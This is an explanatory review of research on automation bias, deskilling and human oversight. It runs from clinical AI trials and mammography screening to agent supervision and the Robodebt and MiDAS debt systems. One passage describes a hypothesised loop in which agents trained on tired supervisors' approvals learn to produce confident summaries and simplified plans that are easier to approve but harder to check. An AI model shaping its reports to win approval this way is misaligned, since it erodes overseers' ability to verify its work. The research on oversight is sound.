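The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial never found out whether their diagnoses were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether feedback corrects misplaced trust, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

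The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians nevertheless treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56 percent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

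In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The physicians gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 0.

The physicians' choices made the labels look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only about 14 of the 30 others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated patients across the two labels. In the second experiment, the physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but physicians treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that, on average, only six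 or seven went untreated. Similarly, a lender that refuses applicants doesn't find out which of them would have repaid.

Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users, who saw a similar classification without being told that it came from AI. The two studies are only loosely comparable because the participants were different, but the result lends some support to the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. People may trust an official-looking label wherever it comes from. In the first experiment, physicians who thought more highly of AI did not follow the labels any more closely, which also fits this explanation.

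The task was artificial, since real doctors know a patient's history and usually have more than two options. The physicians also had no reason to think the classifier was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. The effect may be smaller in ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors would have done if an assessment had been wrong.

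### Warnings and confidence displays

The simplest remedy is to warn people that a system makes mistakes, but a general warning does not help them tell which recommendations are wrong. Someone who knows only that a system is right 90 percent of the time has the same reason to trust every recommendation. A confidence display is meant to solve this by showing how likely each recommendation is to be right.

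*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of information together. In this trial, 72 physicians with training in AI evaluated six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

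The true effect could therefore be anything from slight to large, and the trial cannot show which of the two aids was responsible. The rating also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a correct answer more easily than one that language models tend to share.

Suspicion is more useful in trials where half the advice is wrong than in ordinary work. Suppose a warning makes people more suspicious of all advice, raising *b* in the earlier example from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowering *a* from 0.95 to 0.92. When half the advice is wrong, team accuracy rises from 0.675 to 0.735, and the warning looks like a success. When only a tenth is wrong, accuracy falls from 0.895 to 0.883. A traffic light that is usually right could raise both *a* and *b*, which would help in either setting. To find out whether it does, researchers need to report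 results separately for right and wrong advice.

### Explanations and citations

Another common remedy is to have the system give reasons or cite sources that people can check. This helps only if the reasons or sources look worse when the advice is wrong. A language model can usually produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer too, and a cited passage about the right disease can seem to support a claim that it does not establish.

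Chanda and colleagues asked each physician to judge, before deciding whether to change an answer, whether each passage that CORA cited supported CORA's answer. The judgements were closely related to what the physicians did next:

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77 percent) | 17 of 50 (34 percent) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35 percent) | 23 of 25 (92 percent) |

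On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8 percent of the time when they did not, so it was sensible on average to give more weight to answers that seemed to have support. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Those 23 cases are a small sample, and the researchers did not vary the citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already begun to agree with the answer. A better experiment would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only share their subject, and no passages at all. Other evidence suggests that the appearance of support can sway people. Chanda and colleagues cite one study in which citations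 raised people's stated trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked them at random, and another in which highlighted areas on medical images made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses.

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the case again. In the refund case, the software could show the order date and the delivery date side by side and highlight the one it used. The clerk would then see the mistake in seconds.

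### Judging before seeing the advice

If people anchor on advice, an obvious precaution is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing a task so that people must think about a case before they can accept a recommendation. Other forms make people wait for the advice, ask for it or carry out a specific check.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing clinicians the AI's analysis before they answered with showing it afterward. They gave 70 clinicians the same kind of written cases as in the 2024 trial, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the clinician's and point out where they disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the analysis and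 82 percent after.

The overall difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Committing to an answer first showed no benefit and may have done some harm. However, the researchers did not plant any errors, and the model alone scored 87 percent. When advice is this good, anything that makes people rely on it less is likely to lower their scores, even if it helps them reject the occasional mistake.

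The AI was less useful as a second opinion partly because the clinicians had pasted their own answers into the prompt along with the case, so its opinion was no longer independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI had. The model had instructions to ignore the clinician's answers, but they still influenced it. Designers can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before its prompt includes the clinician's view.

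Judging a case before seeing the advice is not enough to prevent automation bias. The pathologists and dermatologists in the earlier experiments also did this, and wrong advice still changed some of their right answers. The dermatologists even had to assess the evidence for CORA's answer before changing their own, a fairly demanding form of cognitive forcing. A first answer does leave a record of any disagreement with the advice, which an organisation can use to send the case to someone else.

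### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

All these remedies show the advice to a person and try to improve what the person does with it. The alternative is to decide in advance who should handle which case. For a case *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the system would be right and *h*(*x*) the probability that the person would be right alone. The *deferral rule* is:

- if *m*(*x*) > *h*(*x*), use the system's answer;
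- otherwise, send the case to the person.

Suppose 80 percent of cases are routine, and the system is right in 96 percent of them. In the other 20 percent, which are unusual, it is right 66 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.66 = 0.90, as in the earlier example. The person is right 80 percent of the time in both groups. The rule gives the routine cases to the system and the unusual ones to the person, for an accuracy of 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.928. That is better than the person alone (0.80), the system alone (0.90) or the person with advice on every case (0.895). When some mistakes are worse than others, the rule should compare the expected harm of each choice instead of the chance of being right.

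With accurate probabilities, the rule does at least as well on average as the better of the person and the system working alone. But it needs good estimates for individual cases, which overall accuracy figures cannot provide. If the system is confident but wrong about an unusual case, the rule will not send that case to the only person who might have caught the mistake. Estimating *h*(*x*) also requires records of how well people do unaided. Once the system handles all the routine cases, nobody records how well people do on them, and people may lose the skill to handle them.

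The German company Vara sells a mammogram-reading system that refers some decisions to radiologists in this way. BioWorld's *New study signals potential of uniting AI and radiologists* reports that, in a large study, the combination did better than unaided radiologists or the AI alone.

### How a mammography trial divided the work

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial compared this with letting an AI system decide how much human attention each mammogram got. A person still read every mammogram, so the system did not decide any screening result alone.

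In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe a system that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Roughly a tenth of examinations received each score.

| Risk score | Radiologists reading the examination | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software hid its marks on the image until they turned them on, which they were instructed to do only at the end of the reading. They therefore searched the image themselves before seeing which areas the AI had marked. For the 1 percent of examinations with the highest risk, they were instructed to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could take any difficult case to a meeting where two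 radiologists decided together.

With AI support, radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. With standard double reading, they found 262 among 52,872, or 5.0 per 1,000. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, and radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings with AI support (61,248 compared with 109,692).

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not by itself show that radiologists missed fewer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of more than 18 percent, which met the trial's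 standard for being no worse. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

The rate of these cancers is also some evidence of whether the AI caused errors of omission. A radiologist who sees a low risk score may look less carefully, and no second radiologist will read the image. If this had led to many more missed cancers, they should have appeared before the next screening round. The overall rate did not rise, but radiologists could have missed more cancers among the low scores and fewer among the high ones.

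The trial compared two whole procedures, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from hiding the marks, from sending high-risk images to two readers or from the accuracy of the software. Other ways of dividing the work have also done well. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's result. Any image that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had found anything. This fully protects the radiologists' independence but does not reduce the number of readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a study of 463,094 women in Germany found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

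Screening suits this kind of cooperation better than much other work because the task is narrow, the images are similar, and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes. The Swedish radiologists were also well placed to disagree with the software. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience reading screening images, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

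## How automation weakens people's ability to take over

Organisations that automate a task usually count on people to take over when the system fails. But people who no longer do the task may lose track of the current case, and over time they may also lose the skill. They can often catch up on a case in minutes or hours, but recovering a lost skill takes practice.

### The work that automation leaves behind

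*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then watches the machine and takes over in abnormal conditions, which are the hardest to handle. By then, the operator has lost the routine work that used to provide practice.

Suppose a clerk handles 50 refund requests a day, and then an agent starts resolving 48 of them and passing on the two it can't, so the clerk sees only disputed or confusing cases. After a year, the clerk may be slower to notice that a delivery date looks wrong, because they have seen so few ordinary orders to compare it with.

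Bainbridge separates three things that an operator needs in order to take over:

- Manual skill. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with few, well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Without practice, an experienced operator becomes an inexperienced one again.
- Knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind only by acting and seeing the results. Classroom teaching cannot replace it.
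- A picture of the current state. Operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one up. Someone called to an emergency has to act without it.

The first operators to supervise an automated plant are people who used to run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that they relied on skills their successors would never acquire, so a company could automate successfully for years before the problem appeared.

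Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

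Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown, instead of relying on a person, where shutting down is simple and cheap. In other cases, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they have the least experience with faults.

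### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a related trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works and makes them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Three of them and another researcher had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

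Their main measures were:

- Routine performance, or how well the person and the automation did together while the automation worked. In one kind of task, this was the time taken to identify a fault.
- Performance after failure, or how well the person did the same task by hand once the automation had broken down completely.
- *Situation awareness*, or how well a person perceives and understands the current state of the system. Some experimenters tested it by asking participants about that state during the task. Others inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice.
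- Workload, or how demanding people found the task.

The experiments covered very different tasks, so the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. A tau of 1 means every increase in automation raised the score, and −1 means every increase lowered it. Suppose people work with no automation, some or a lot, and the automation then fails. If those who had some do best afterwards, those who had none come second and those who had a lot come last, C is 1, D is 2 and tau is −0.33.

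| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation thus tended to go with better routine performance, less awareness and worse performance after a failure. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how much worse people did. The benefit for routine performance is well supported, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. If they had used the more usual test for effects in either direction, neither the loss of awareness nor the decline after failure would have been significant at the conventional threshold. The awareness measure is also partly based on whether people accepted wrong advice, so it cannot independently explain why they accept it.

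In the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after failure. The researchers suggest that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the action themselves than when the system chooses it. They therefore advise keeping people involved in decisions wherever someone may have to take over.

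This boundary also separates systems that answer questions from systems that recommend decisions. A clerk who gets only a delivery date still has to work through the case, while one who gets a proposed refusal can simply accept it. If the system goes down, the first clerk is better prepared to continue without it.

But the figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Two people who wrote the meta-analysis had also worked on both experiments. The idea that harm increases at this boundary is plausible and worth considering in design, but far from established.

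### The dispute over expert operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

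Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) had already presented another simulator experiment with a similar result. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the support system, which may have weakened any effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed to three experiments in the meta-analysis that had used more realistic tasks and measured awareness, none of which found that it changed with the degree of automation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether ranking automation by degree is useful for designing complex systems at all.

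Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that supported the crews kept working. Better software could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence about what happens when the software itself stops or gives wrong instructions. The awareness questionnaire covered which measurements were important, not their current values. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

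With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, and because it did not measure routine performance, it could not show both sides of the trade-off. The operators reported more difficulty staying involved when the automation did more, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended their questionnaire by saying that it detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory.

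The reply shows that the nuclear experiment did not refute the trade-off, but Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it holds for experts remains open. The experiment barely tested the prediction that people do worse when their automation breaks. A separate prediction is that working automation makes people worse at handling faults elsewhere, and the experiment is some evidence against a large effect of that kind.

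Some failures don't fit clearly on either side of this distinction. On the Boeing 737 MAX, faulty sensor data triggered an automatic function when it should not have activated. The function worked as programmed, but the pilots still had to deal with the result. An agent that relies on a wrong customer record creates the same kind of problem for its supervisor.

Laboratory experiments may also make taking over look easier than it is. They usually include several failures in one session, and people tend to notice later failures better than the first. Someone supervising a reliable system at work may go months before seeing a failure. Short experiments reveal little about whether skills fade over that time.

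### Detection rates after doctors got used to AI

Researchers can measure such a loss in colonoscopy. During the examination, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

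Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

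Before the change, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison centres that had not adopted AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the lower detection rate.

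The results with AI also complicate the explanation. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. That was higher than the rate without AI in the same period, but lower than the 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. If the software helped, the lower rate suggests that something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may overstate its benefit.

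Much of the decline came from the five women among the doctors, whose combined rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially highest. Unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the decline.

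Even if AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less thoroughly because they expected the software to point things out. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A habit like that could develop quickly and might disappear just as fast.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, describe the change as "skill reallocation". A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong. They propose regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish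 researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
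|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but a smaller one is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. A decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 millimetres would not have shown up.

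Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if switching back and forth temporarily makes doctors less attentive. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, though general improvement over that time could again have hidden a loss.

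Whether people who train with AI ever acquire the skill is a separate question. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill and concludes that the size and duration of any effect remain unknown.

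### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to agents and claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, its tool calls and their results while doing their own work. The agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it, so the person starts to take shortcuts. The agent also does the work that would have kept the person's knowledge fresh.

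There is fairly direct evidence that people take shortcuts when checking an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and can be reasonable when the tests are good. They show that people check less than they could, which doesn't establish that their ability to check has declined.

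Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that people lose ability comes mainly from research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and studies of chatbots. In one chatbot study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Lower connectivity during an easier task is not evidence of lasting damage, and writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. None of the studies they describe tests people's ability to oversee agents before and after months of doing so.

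People may also learn from supervising automation. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in controlling the process and thinking about it. Similarly, someone who often corrects an agent may learn how it tends to fail. If so, the danger is greatest with agents that rarely need correction but still make serious mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can train agents on people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever looks convincing, this training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve and harder to check. Other research supports parts of this argument, for example by finding that people prefer models that agree with them too readily, but the whole loop remains a hypothesis. It also depends on developers treating approval as proof of good work, and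 they can avoid that mistake by independently checking a sample of approved actions.

Their remedies combine changes to the software with changes to the job:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Make people think before accepting | Record a judgement before seeing the agent's; ask what assumption an approval rests on |
| Save attention for important decisions | Limit what the agent may do alone; group related changes for review; automate simple checks |
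| Measure the quality of oversight | Track review times and disagreements; plant known errors |
| Maintain skills | Do the task regularly without AI; teach people how the system fails |
| Limit fatigue | Schedule breaks; rotate tasks; share long shifts |
| Give people reasons to object | Choose reviewers who know the work and do not benefit from approval; drop targets for volume |

Mitchell and colleagues expect such measures to remain necessary even with better agents and explanations, partly because people seldom read explanations closely. Still, most of the remedies come from research on other systems, and some are new proposals that nobody has tested on people supervising agents. Even a well-founded remedy may not help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did no better overall when they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

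Bainbridge's argument most directly supports having people regularly work without AI, and the extra mistakes this would cause are easy to estimate. Suppose people are right 90 percent of the time with a system and 80 percent without it. If they handle 50 of every 1,000 cases alone, they will make about 10 mistakes in those cases instead of 5. In return, staff keep using some of their skills, and the organisation learns how well they would cope if the system failed. But it is unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, so if AI caused their decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it.

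Planted errors test people's attention more directly. A company might insert a wrong delivery date into an agent's proposed refund decision, block the decision from taking effect, and see whether the clerk notices the error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that employers could misuse records of missed errors to judge workers' performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better. Bainbridge had warned that operators who see a computer fail more often, even because someone arranged it, will stop trusting it. Telling staff that some errors are tests, and revealing each one afterwards, might reduce this loss of trust, but staff would then be looking for planted errors, which may not resemble the ones the agent makes.

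## How wrong outputs spread through organisations

If the first person to receive a wrong output doesn't catch it, it enters a record that people elsewhere rely on. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly calculates that a woman owes $1,200. The collections office receives her name and the amount, but not the calculation. Its job is only to collect debts, so it takes the money from her wages without checking whether she owes it. To get the money back, she must prove that she never owed it, perhaps with payslips from a job she left years ago.

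Several conditions let an error travel this way:

- Scale. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets their own cases wrong, while software can repeat the mistake in every similar case in the country.
- Speed. An agency may send out thousands of demands before it decides the first complaint.
- Lost provenance. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from. Once someone copies a figure into a new file without its source, a guess looks the same as a checked fact.
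- Costly appeals. Someone who would need three days to contest a $300 demand may simply pay, and the agency may take the payment as a sign that the debt was real.
- Staff without time or authority to disagree. Automation bias makes people less likely to notice an error, but a clerk who does notice one may still have no power to stop the demand.

Each of these conditions was present in at least one of two government systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, that inquiries and courts later examined in detail.

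### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme turned those totals into debts:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
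2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to do so, treat the difference as undeclared income and demand repayment.

In a simplified example, a man earns $26,000 in six months and then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar he earned. Averaging spreads his earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, giving $1,000 in each, enough to reduce his benefit to nothing. He therefore appears to owe 13 × $500, or $6,500. The method would have been right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but it failed people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits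 for part of a year.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the Robodebt scheme, had compared tax and benefit records for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that under Robodebt the department could raise a debt from the tax data without confirmation from anyone. In late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

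Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. According to the Royal Commission, staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people had made contact. The system raised debts against people who did not reply, even though they may have moved house or not understood the letter. Replying could also lead to a false debt, because some people confirmed the correct annual total without being warned that the system would then average it.

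By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Some recipients probably had been overpaid, but averaging could not establish who they were or how much they owed, so the amounts refunded and cancelled do not measure the size of the errors.

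Several people and institutions had the chance to stop the scheme:

| When | Warning or check | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 left out averaging and said that no new law was necessary |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | Officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and he reported that the system raised accurate debts |
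| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases but kept averaging in others; the tribunal did not publish the rulings |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that the method was not permissible | Officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence | In November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone |

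The Ombudsman's conclusion spread much as the false debts did. Ministers and officials cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful, although he had relied on what officials told him. The Australian Government's *Government Response* lists 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four-fifths came after newspapers had reported the faults.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department in 2015 and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and had too little admissible evidence to recommend prosecution. The findings matter for designing oversight because an outside reviewer who relies on the organisation's own account can miss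 a fault that some of its staff already know about.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut to accuse people of fraud. Its computer system, MiDAS, searched for discrepancies in claimants' records. The court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a case claimants brought over the system, describes an "income-spreading" formula that spread a person's income for a quarter evenly across its weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the formula would assign her $500 a week for the eight weeks when she had earned nothing.

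The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the next steps in a later opinion in the case. The system flagged a discrepancy, generated a questionnaire, reached a decision using a logic tree (a fixed series of if-then rules) and began collection, which could include taking tax refunds and part of a person's wages. The questionnaire did not explain what had triggered the flag. Failing to return it or choosing certain answers led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The penalty was four times the amount in question. MiDAS went further than Robodebt by treating a discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty as well as debt.

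The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for cases in which nobody had appealed:

| Original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
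| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

Cases that went to an investigator had fewer wrong findings, though they may have differed in other ways. Investigators still let many wrong accusations through, probably in part because averaging wages was the agency's own practice. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72 percent of an earlier batch of 6,872 reversals involved averaged wages. Until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, an investigator could follow the agency's rules carefully and still reach the same wrong conclusion as the computer.

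Together, the two rows give a reversal rate of about 70 percent, lower than the figures that news reports often quoted. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 percent of findings were wrong, but that review covered only some of the cases. A figure of 92 percent came from appeals, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency, assessing its own past decisions, said that most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud.

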